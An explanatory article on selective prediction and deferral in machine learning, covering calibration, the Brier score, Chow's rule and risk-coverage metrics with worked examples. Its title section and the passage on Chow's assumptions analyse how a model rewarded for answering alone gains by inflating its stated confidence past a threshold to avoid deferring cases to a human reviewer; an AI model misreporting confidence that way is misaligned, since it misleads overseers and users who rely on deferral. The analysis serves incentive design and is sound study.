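# Selective prediction, learning to defer, and the incentive to overstate confidence near the threshold

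## What does it mean for a model to abstain or defer, and what is a confidence threshold?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some cases and abstains on others, usually according to how confident it is. In the related practice of learning to defer, developers train the model to hand some cases to someone else. For example, a hospital might use a model to read chest scans and set a confidence threshold of 75%. If the model finds no tumour in a scan and states a confidence of 72%, the scan goes to a radiologist. At a stated confidence of 76%, the finding would go straight into the patient's record.

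Whether the scan goes to the radiologist depends on the model's reported confidence (72%) and the threshold (75%). If the developer trains the model with a reward for each scan it completes alone, the model misses that reward whenever a scan goes to the radiologist. If the reward instead depends only on how accurate the stated confidence turns out to be, the threshold does not affect the reward. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that are rewarded for acting alone, such as a coding agent that states 92% confidence in a change to a program before committing it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) describes such a report as "paid for twice", once for being accurate and once for what it authorizes.

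### Abstention and deferral

Abstention means declining to answer, with no one specified to take the case. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" has abstained. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in large language models (the systems behind chatbots), lists several reasons to abstain. The question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may be too unsure of its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. A confidence threshold deals only with the model's uncertainty, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison if the chatbot were certain of the recipe.

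Deferral means passing the case to a named alternative, such as a human expert or another model. The scan in the example is deferred, because a particular radiologist reads it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave their model the option of outputting PASS, which sent the case to an outside decision-maker. They pointed out that in practice someone often has to decide every case, whether or not the model does. So whether the model should pass on a case depends partly on how good the recipient is at cases of that kind, which the model's own confidence does not measure.

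### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose the model reads ten scans, with confidences of 98, 95, 91, 88, 84, 79, 72, 66, 58 and 51%. It is wrong only on the scans at 88, 72, 58 and 51%. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

| Threshold | Scans answered | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
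| 60% | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 75% | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 85% | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give general definitions of coverage and selective risk. The function g(x) is 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it declines, and the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Coverage is the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of ℓ · g(x) divided by coverage. When the model answers every case, selective risk equals the ordinary error rate.

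Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk but reduces coverage. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) also qualifies this claim with "usually", and the table shows an exception. Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% removes two correct answers but keeps the mistake made at 88% confidence, so the risk goes up. A model can also avoid all errors by declining every case, so neither risk nor coverage is very informative without the other. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) accordingly compares methods at matched coverage, so that no method looks good merely by answering less.

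In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to pick one of the four, it was right 63.7% of the time. They then added a fifth option for declining, with a prompt that urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined 56.6%. Its coverage was 43.4% and its selective risk was about 31%, down from an error rate of 36.3% when it had to answer every question.

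GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an error is compared with no answer, and Chow's rule turns that comparison into a confidence threshold.

### Calibration

Comparing a confidence of 72% with a threshold of 75% makes sense only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the scans to which it assigns 70% confidence. The figures below are invented and show two models, each with 100 answers at every level of confidence.

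| Stated confidence | Share correct, model A | Share correct, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% |

Model A is calibrated, but model B's answers at 80% confidence clear a threshold of 75% and are right only 68% of the time. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For model B it is 9.75 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues got 4.6 points for GPT-4o after rescaling its probabilities to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

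Selective prediction can work without calibration. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out that a confidence score used to choose which cases to decline has to rank them coherently but need not be a probability. Model B's scores put its answers in the same order as model A's, so anyone who has seen the table can raise model B's threshold to 90%, where the remaining answers are right 77% of the time. Ranking is not enough when someone sets the threshold in advance from the penalties for errors and never checks it against results.

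A model that states 70% confidence on every scan and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct readings from its wrong ones. It lacks what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness. Their example is a weather forecast that only repeats the historical record for the date, which is calibrated by construction but often not very informative.

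### The Brier score and strict properness

A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty based on the probability a forecaster stated and what happened. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster does best by stating the probability it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His rule, now called the Brier score, gives a loss of (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

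Let p be the true probability, meaning the chance of success that the model privately knows (an assumption of the formal models, and a generous one). Take p = 0.7. The model doesn't know whether this particular answer is right, so it can only compare expected losses:

- Reporting 0.7 gives 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

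The exaggeration costs 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)². This is no accident of the numbers. Multiplying out p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² gives

expected loss = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, 0.21 here, is the same whatever the report. The first term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only at r = p and grows with the square of the distance between r and p, so a report of 0.5 adds the same 0.04 as a report of 0.9.

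A strictly proper scoring rule scores a reported probability so that the expected score is best only when the report equals the true probability. Here the score is a loss, so the best score is the lowest. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper, because no report scores better than the true probability, but it is not strictly proper, because other reports score equally well.

Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the loss were the distance between r and y, without the square. At p = 0.7, the expected loss would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as r rises. The model would minimize its expected loss by reporting 1.0, complete certainty, despite an estimated 30% chance of being wrong. Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also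 strictly proper.

A strictly proper scoring rule makes reporting one's own estimate the best policy, but it can't make that estimate accurate. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time, it will report 0.9, and its average penalty will be 0.04 higher than if it had reported 0.7.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

In the formal models, p is given, but for a real language model it has to be estimated, and there are several ways to do that.

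Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. If the answer is a single token, such as the number of a multiple-choice option, its probability can be used directly as the confidence. Kumaran and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the numbers 1 to 4 immediately after the word "Answer:". Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers, because the probability is split across many wordings of the same answer.

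Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it. In the same experiments, the researchers showed each model its own earlier answer and had it pick one of ten grades of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence predicted which answers were right less well than the token probabilities did, and the two measures were only loosely correlated, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. An answer can therefore clear a 75% threshold on one measure and miss it on the other, so whoever sets the threshold has to say which measure it applies to.

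Agreement between samples requires neither the token probabilities nor the model's opinion of itself. The user puts the same question to the model twenty times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counts. If sixteen of the twenty runs give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. (A model can of course give the same wrong answer twenty times.)

The remaining source is a trained probe. This is a small separate model, often just a linear formula, that researchers fit to the large model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to inspection, at the last token before it answered. The probes accounted for up to 58% of the variance in the model's token-probability confidence and up to 39% of the variance in its stated confidence. The same activations were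 much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The token probabilities scored about the same, at 0.62.

Of these, only the stated number is a report in the everyday sense. The others are measurements that someone takes of the model. That probably makes them harder to raise on purpose, but training that rewarded high values could in principle raise any of them.

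### Overconfidence and inflation

Overconfidence is confidence above actual accuracy, whatever the cause. Inflation is the part of a model's reported confidence that exceeds its own estimate because of the result the report gets.

Suppose the scan-reading model states 80% confidence on a batch of scans and is right on 70% of them. This overconfidence could have different causes. The model may have misjudged its own accuracy, with 80% as its best estimate. Its training may have favoured high numbers, perhaps because the people rating its answers liked them to sound sure, so that it states 80% whether or not the number affects any decision. Or its own estimate may have been 70%, and it stated 80% to be given the scans. Only the last case is inflation, and the calibration table would look the same in all three.

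The table can look perfect even when inflation is present. If a model's private estimate is ten points too low and it adds ten points to get past a threshold, its report comes out exactly calibrated. Lovén and Tarkoma avoid this problem by defining both terms relative to the reporter's own probability, p. They call a report calibrated when it equals p, and they measure inflation as the amount by which the reporter's reward-maximizing report exceeds the truthful one. This works in theory, where p is given, but an actual language model's private estimate is hard to find.

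Under the Brier score alone, a model with a true probability of 0.72 increases its expected penalty by stating 0.75, but only by 0.03², or 0.0009. If stating 0.75 also lets it answer a case it would otherwise defer, the reward for answering could outweigh that loss. The test of any such rule is therefore whether truthful reporting gives the model a higher expected reward than misreporting.

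## When should a model abstain if it knows its chance of being right?

The standard answer comes from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957) wanted a character reader to make as few mistakes as possible on deteriorated type, so he allowed it to reject a character instead of naming it. Chow (1970) mentions rescanning and manual inspection as ways to handle the rejects. Both papers assume that the machine can calculate the exact probability of every possible character, given what its sensor picked up. The possible characters are the classes, and p is the largest of their probabilities.

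### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the model answers, it should name the most probable class, because no other class is more likely to be right. It will then be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Answering is cheaper when

1 − p < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c.

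The threshold t is therefore 1 − c. When p is exactly 1 − c, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss.

The same rule applies to any number of cases. The total cost is a sum with one term per case, and no decision changes another case's term, so the model minimizes the total by minimizing each term. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, derives the rule in the same way for any kind of loss: abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least c.

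Suppose a bank uses a machine to read the amounts on cheques. If correcting a misread digit costs $1 and setting a cheque aside costs 5 cents, then c is 0.05 and the machine should read the digit only when its chance of being right is above 95%. If setting a cheque aside costs 30 cents, the threshold drops to 70%.

With two classes, a model should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.5 or more. The larger of two probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.5, so the model's best guess is wrong at most half the time, and abstaining can't improve on that. Like most researchers in the area, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) consider only c below 0.5 in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. With more classes, abstaining can be worthwhile at a higher penalty. On a question with four options, the best guess may have only a 25% chance of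 being right, so abstaining can be better than answering at any c below 0.75.

Chow's 1957 paper allows any costs, provided that an error costs more than a rejection and a rejection more than a correct answer. If w_c, w_r and w_m are the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and a misreading, the threshold is

t = (w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c).

The numerator is the loss from an error minus the loss from abstaining, and the denominator is the loss from an error minus the loss from a correct answer. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these differences, so adding the same amount to all three losses or doubling them all doesn't change it.

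A single threshold is not enough when some errors are worse than others. Chow's example is that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. His general solution is to calculate the expected loss from each possible answer and from abstaining, then choose the option with the lowest. For the scan-reading model, suppose that missing a tumour has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and abstaining 0.05, and let q be the probability of a tumour. Reporting "no tumour" has an expected loss of q, so the model should do so only when q is below 0.05, meaning it is more than 95% sure that there is no tumour. Reporting "tumour" has an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 − q), which is below 0.05 when q is above 0.5, so the model should report a tumour when it is more than 50% sure that there is one.

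The penalty for abstaining can also vary from case to case, for instance because declining a scan at night delays treatment by hours. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) write this penalty as c(x) in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, which makes the threshold 1 − c(x). They also derive the rule for a model that predicts a number, such as the width of a tumour, and is penalized by the square of its error. It should abstain when the variance of the true value, given the model's input, exceeds c(x). If c(x) is 4 square millimetres, the model should abstain whenever the standard deviation is above 2 millimetres.

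### What a declined case buys

A model that abstains may avoid an error, but often it gives up a right answer instead. Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, is about how many right answers a model gives up for each error it avoids.

Suppose a model has 1,000 cases, and raising its threshold from 80% to 81% makes it decline 40 more of them. Its chance of being right on each of those 40 was between 80% and 81%, so the change removes about 8 errors and 32 right answers. As the increase in the threshold gets smaller, the number of errors removed per extra case declined approaches 1 − t, the probability of error at the threshold t.

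The proof takes two lines with the formulas in Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Let f(w) be the density of cases on which the largest class probability is w. With two classes, the share of cases that the model declines is R(t) and the share that it answers wrongly is E(t), where

R(t) = ∫ f(w) dw, from ½ to t

E(t) = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, from t to 1.

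Raising t by a small amount dt increases R by f(t)dt and reduces E by (1 − t)f(t)dt, so dE/dR = −(1 − t).

| Threshold | Errors avoided per 100 further cases declined | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 75% | 25 | 75 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 99 |

Declining the first cases therefore avoids the most errors per case, and avoiding each further error means giving up more right answers. Chow's rule amounts to raising the threshold until declining one more case would avoid only c errors on average.

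When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decline questions, it gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, or about 1.5 per error. If the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining, this beats answering everything when c is below 229/566, or about 0.40. But this is an average over all the questions GPT-4o declined, while the relation above concerns the ones it was closest to answering, so a model could do better than answering everything and still decline too often.

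The relation also lets an operator estimate the error rate without knowing which answers were wrong. The operator can raise the threshold in small steps, count how many more cases the machine declines at each step, multiply each count by the error probability at that threshold, and add up the results. Chow suggested this practical use in the 1970 paper. It works only if the probabilities are exact. Model B in the earlier calibration example is right on 68% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, so the operator would estimate 20 errors per 100 such answers when there are 32.

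Hellman and Raviv derive a limit on how often a model can decline to answer. If it would be wrong on 10% of cases when answering all of them, it can decline at most 40% of them at a confidence threshold of 75%. Each declined case has at least a 25% chance of error, and 25% of 40% is the full 10%. If a model declines much more than this over a large number of cases, its confidences must be too low for its accuracy.

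With exact probabilities, raising the threshold can't raise the expected selective risk either, because it removes the predictions most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the risk rose because of one unlucky error among only ten scans.

### Writing the threshold into a test score

Examiners usually give points instead of charging costs. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, and this is above 0 when p is above k/(1 + k). To get a threshold of t, the examiner solves t = k/(1 + k) and finds a penalty of

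k = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, the same number as in the last column of the table above. At that threshold, abstaining gives up three right answers for each error it avoids, so a penalty of 3 gives answering and abstaining the same expected score.

The table below shows four questions on which the model has different chances of being right. The middle column uses the penalty of 3. The right-hand column uses a scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for declining.

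| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering (wrong = −3, declined = 0) | Expected score for answering (wrong = 0, declined = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | −0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | −0.8 | 0.55 |

With the penalty of 3, a model's expected total score is 0.2 points if it answers every question, 0.8 if it answers only the first, 1.2 if it answers the first two, and 1.0 if it answers the first three. Its best choice is therefore to answer the first two and abstain on the rest.

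The other scheme leads to the same choices. Answering earns an expected p points and declining earns 0.75, so the model should again answer only the first two questions, for an expected total of 3.30 against 3.05 for answering all four. In general, giving t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one sets the threshold at t. The two schemes differ only in scale and offset. Multiplying the first scheme's scores for right, declined and wrong answers, which are 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), by 1 − t gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, and adding t to each gives 1, t and 0. Totals aren't comparable between the schemes. For example, a model that declines every question averages 0 points under the first and 0.75 under the second.

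Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering are then both zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

### Only the side of the threshold matters

Neither scheme requires an exact value of p. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that at c = 0.2, a model should answer if p is above 0.8, and that checking whether p is also above 0.88 or 0.96 would not change that decision.

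They use this to build a method that never estimates a probability. With two classes and c = 0.2, the model only has to determine whether the chance of a tumour is above 80% and whether it is above 20%. It reports a tumour if the chance is above 80%, reports no tumour if the chance is 20% or lower, and declines otherwise. A separate classifier can learn each of these distinctions from training examples if its two kinds of error have unequal losses. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 0.8 and a miss has a loss of 0.2. Saying "tumour" then has an expected loss of 0.8(1 − q) and saying "no tumour" has an expected loss of 0.2q, so the first is smaller exactly when q is above 0.8. Swapping the two losses moves the cut-off to 0.2. For more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class.

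Making the wrong choice between answering and abstaining also loses few points when p is close to the threshold. Under the penalty of 3, answering a question with p = 0.74 loses 0.04 points on average compared with abstaining, while answering one with p = 0.55 loses 0.8.

For the same reason, these scores reveal very little about p. If a model outputs 99% on every case where its true probability is 80%, its score at a threshold of 75% doesn't change, because it would have answered those cases anyway. Learning the probability itself requires a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

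### Fixed cost, fixed coverage or a limit on errors

So far, the user has set a penalty for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits this version of the problem to Chow's 1970 paper, but it already appears in his 1957 paper. The user can instead fix how many cases the model may decline and ask for the fewest errors, which the 1957 paper also covers. Or the user can limit errors and ask for the fewest declined cases, as Chow did in 1970.

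If the coverage is fixed, the best rule is again a threshold. Suppose a model answers one case at 70% and declines another at 80%. Swapping them leaves the coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.1, so the best selection must consist of the cases with the highest p, down to some cut-off. A limit on errors leads to a cut-off by much the same reasoning, since the cases with the highest p add the fewest expected errors.

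Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of being right on 60 of 100 cases, 0.80 on 30 and 0.75 on 10. If the penalty for abstaining is between 0.20 and 0.25 of the penalty for an error, the model should answer the first 90 cases, with 9 expected errors. A user would get the same selection by fixing the coverage at 90%, or by asking for as many answers as possible with a selective risk of at most 10%. Fixing the coverage therefore implies a penalty for abstaining in that range, even if the user never states one.

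Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not always the best solution when the answered cases must meet a minimum accuracy. The same 100 cases can show why. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 8%. Answering the first 60 cases gives a risk of 5%, and adding the next 30 raises it to 10%, which exceeds the limit. If the model has to treat cases with equal p alike, its best option is to answer the 60 surest and the 10 least sure, for 5.5 expected errors in 70 answers (7.9%), and decline the 30 in between. If it may choose randomly among cases with equal p, it does better by answering the 60 surest and a random half of the 30, for 6 expected errors in 75 answers, or exactly 8%. This is a threshold of 80% with random selection among the cases exactly at the threshold. When p varies smoothly and few cases share a value, the problem nearly disappears.

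(Chow's own limit is on errors as a share of all cases, declined ones included, whereas selective risk divides by the cases answered. Once the coverage is fixed the two differ only by a constant factor, but a limit of 8% is stricter on the second measure.)

Researchers disagree about which quantity a user is likely to know. Cheng and colleagues think a cost is easier to supply than a rejection rate. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, hold that costs are usually unknown in practice, and they have the user set the highest acceptable rejection rate for each class. Which quantity a user knows probably depends on the setting. A hospital whose radiologists can read 40 extra scans a day knows its rejection rate, and a bank that pays for every correction knows its costs. The choice also matters when cases get harder. With a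 fixed cost, the threshold stays the same and the model abstains more often, while with a fixed coverage, the threshold falls and the model makes more errors.

### What Chow's rule assumes

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability of being right. Guan and colleagues say these probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes using a separate threshold for each class.

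The rule also assumes that the penalty reflects how bad a wrong answer would be for the person using it. A developer who trains a model with a penalty of 3 sets a threshold of 75% for every user. But someone trying to remember the name of a film might welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right (a penalty of about 0.43), while someone checking the dose of a drug might want 99% (a penalty of 99). One solution is to state the penalty in the prompt, if the model can act on it.

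Finally, Chow assumed that the machine gets no separate reward for answering. His character reader calculated the probabilities and applied the threshold itself, using penalties that its designer had chosen. Suppose instead that a model receives the test score, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, plus 0.2 points whenever it answers. At p = 0.72, answering is worth −0.12 points on the test score alone, so the user would want the model to decline. With the bonus, answering is worth 0.08 points to the model. The bonus lowers the model's break-even point from 75% to 70%. If the user sees only the confidence that the model reports, the model gains by reporting more than 75% whenever its actual chance of being right is between 70% and 75%.

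## How is selective prediction done when the probabilities must be estimated?

Chow's rule needs the exact probability that an answer is right. A developer usually has only a confidence score, which may be wrong, and some past cases with known answers. The developer can use those cases to count the model's errors at each possible threshold, then choose a threshold based on the counts.

### A predictor and a selection function

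El-Yaniv and Wiener pair a predictor f, which answers every case, with a selection function g. Earlier, g(x) was either 1 (answer) or 0 (decline), but in their most general version it is the probability of answering, so if g(x) = 0.3, the model answers case x 30% of the time.

El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly studied problems for which a perfect classifier exists. Suppose a spot on a scan is a tumour exactly when it is wider than some unknown cut-off. In the training examples, every spot up to 6 mm was harmless and every spot of 9 mm or more was a tumour, so any cut-off between 6 and 9 mm fits. A model that answers only when all these cut-offs give the same classification will decline the spots between 6 and 9 mm and never be wrong on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. They also show that, for linear classifiers, some distributions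 of cases force the model to decline everything, which makes the guarantee worthless.

Classifiers are rarely perfect on real data, so the selection function usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. The choice of score can matter a great deal, even when the predictor is the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores for neural networks that classify photos. One was the largest of the network's output probabilities. The other came from running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied. When the network answered 60% of cases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

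### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. To build one, sort the cases from most to least confident and add them one at a time. Here are eight invented scans:

| Confidence | Answer | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | right | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 93% | right | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | wrong | 1 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
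| 84% | right | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 78% | right | 1 | 62.5% | 20% |
| 70% | wrong | 2 | 75% | 33.3% |
| 62% | right | 2 | 87.5% | 28.6% |
| 55% | wrong | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |

Each row corresponds to a threshold. At 75%, for example, the model answers the first five scans and gets one wrong, so its selective risk is 20%. The curve is jagged because there are only eight cases, and with thousands it is usually much smoother.

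### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which here is the average of the last column, 0.222. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, AURC estimates the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen at random.

The area depends on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that an inaccurate model has a large area even if its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With three errors in the eight scans, the best possible area is 0.103, and a random order gives 0.375 on average. The paper therefore measures where a model falls between these two values. For the eight scans, that is (0.222 − 0.103)/(0.375 − 0.103), or about 0.44,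 where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make a more serious criticism in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error on the most confident case affects every row of the table, and in the first row it makes the risk 100%. With eight cases, it adds 0.340 to the area, about 22 times as much as an error on the least confident case. As a result, a model that is worse in both respects can still score better on the area. Suppose that, with cases ordered from most to least confident, model C is wrong on its first and eighth, and model D on its third, fourth and fifth.

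| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in eight cases | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that a random right answer outranks a random wrong one | 50% | 40% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.355 | 0.342 |
| Area with errors divided by all cases (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.234 |

Model D makes more errors and ranks its answers less well but has the better area. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the measure in the last row, which divides the number of errors at each threshold by all eight cases instead of by the cases answered. When they re-ranked 13 confidence scores with AUGRC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. In one comparison on small photos, the score with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC because of a few confident errors. The photos involved in those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

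Model D is still the better choice for some users. If a hospital lets a model handle only the quarter of scans it is surest about, model C gets one of its two scans wrong and model D gets both right. Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk over all thresholds, but they still recommend it for judging a model at one known threshold.

Neither area reflects how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two models with errors at the same positions in the ranking have the same AURC, even if one model misses tumours and the other only raises false alarms.

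### Good ranking does not make a threshold safe

Suppose an update to the scan-reading model moves every confidence halfway to 100%, so that 55% becomes 77.5% and 90% becomes 95%. The order of the eight cases doesn't change, so neither do the risk-coverage curve and both areas. But all eight scans now clear the hospital's threshold, which is still 75%, so selective risk rises from 20% to 37.5%.

*ShadowTransfer* (2026) found a failure of this kind in models that detect shadows in overhead images. On new locations, the ordinary AURC worsened by 0.136, while a version that also penalizes wrong probabilities worsened by 0.315, or 2.3 times as much. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the target calibration error to check thresholds directly. It measures how far the actual selective risk is from the target across a range of target error rates.

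A calibration method that keeps the cases in the same order of confidence can correct the decisions made at a fixed threshold, but it can't improve the risk-coverage curve.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

If an operator tries many thresholds on past cases and picks the one with the fewest errors, some of its success is probably luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure in 2017 that allows for this. The operator chooses a maximum selective risk, such as 2%, and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails, such as 0.001. The procedure then uses m held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that the developer did not use to train the model:

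1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the cases that clear the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk. This is the error rate at which the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n cases would be only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the procedure will try.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
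5. Stop after k tries, where k is log₂ m, rounded up, and report the last threshold along with its bound.

In step 3, b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n answers are wrong.

Suppose there are 128 held-out cases, so k is 7, and δ is 5%. At one of the thresholds, the model answers 100 cases and gets all of them right. If this were the only threshold tried, b would be 3.0%, because a model with that error rate would get 100 answers in a row right about 5% of the time. Trying seven thresholds means dividing δ by 7, which raises b to 4.8%. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which applies a similar method to claims about images, notes that skipping such a correction lets the model make more claims but removes the guarantee.

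In the best-known result from the 2017 paper, ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photos, and an answer counted as right if any of the network's top five guesses was right. The target error rate was 2% and δ was 0.001. On about 25,000 new photos, the network answered 59% and was wrong on 1.9% of those. With only one guess per photo, it could answer 26% at the same target.

The bound is valid even if the confidence scores are poor, but the model then answers few cases or the last bound is above the target. The guarantee covers only the average over all answered cases, so a model that meets it may still do badly on a subgroup such as scans of children.

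Certifying each group separately takes more data, as Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails*. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%, the true risk is 5% and δ is 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, an operator needs 179 answered held-out cases for a single group, or 450 in each group if there are fifty groups. If the true risk is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. So a model can meet the limit and still fail to get a certificate because its error rate is close to the limit.

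### Training a model to select

These methods all add a threshold to a trained model. Developers can also train the selection function, which then doesn't have to be a threshold on the predictor's own confidence.

SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) is a single network with two outputs, an answer and a decision about whether to use it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its training as minimizing selective risk subject to a constraint on coverage. If the developer asks for 80% coverage, the training loss includes a penalty whenever coverage falls below 80%. The network can then specialize in the cases it will answer rather than those it will decline. However, a developer who later wants 60% coverage may have to retrain the network to get the full benefit.

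In *Boosting with Abstention*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) train a predictor and a separate rejector together, each from its own family of functions. The training loss is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, as in Chow's rule. Suppose a predictor classifies a spot by its width alone, and its confidence depends on how far that width is from a cut-off. If most of its errors are on blurred scans, no threshold on this confidence will remove them. A separate rejector could decline blurred scans whatever the width of the spot.

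### What limits a selective classifier

A model that is right on five of eight cases could at best answer those five and decline the other three. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far real models fall short of this ideal, and they trace the shortfall to five sources:

- Some cases are unpredictable from the input. If a spot has a 75% chance of being a tumour, nothing in the scan reveals which quarter of such spots are harmless. Even a model with exact probabilities falls short of the ideal for this reason.
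- The model may be too simple to learn the patterns in the data.
- The confidence scores may put the cases in the wrong order.
- The sample used to set the threshold or evaluate the model may be small.
- Training may have stopped short of the best solution, or the cases may have changed since.

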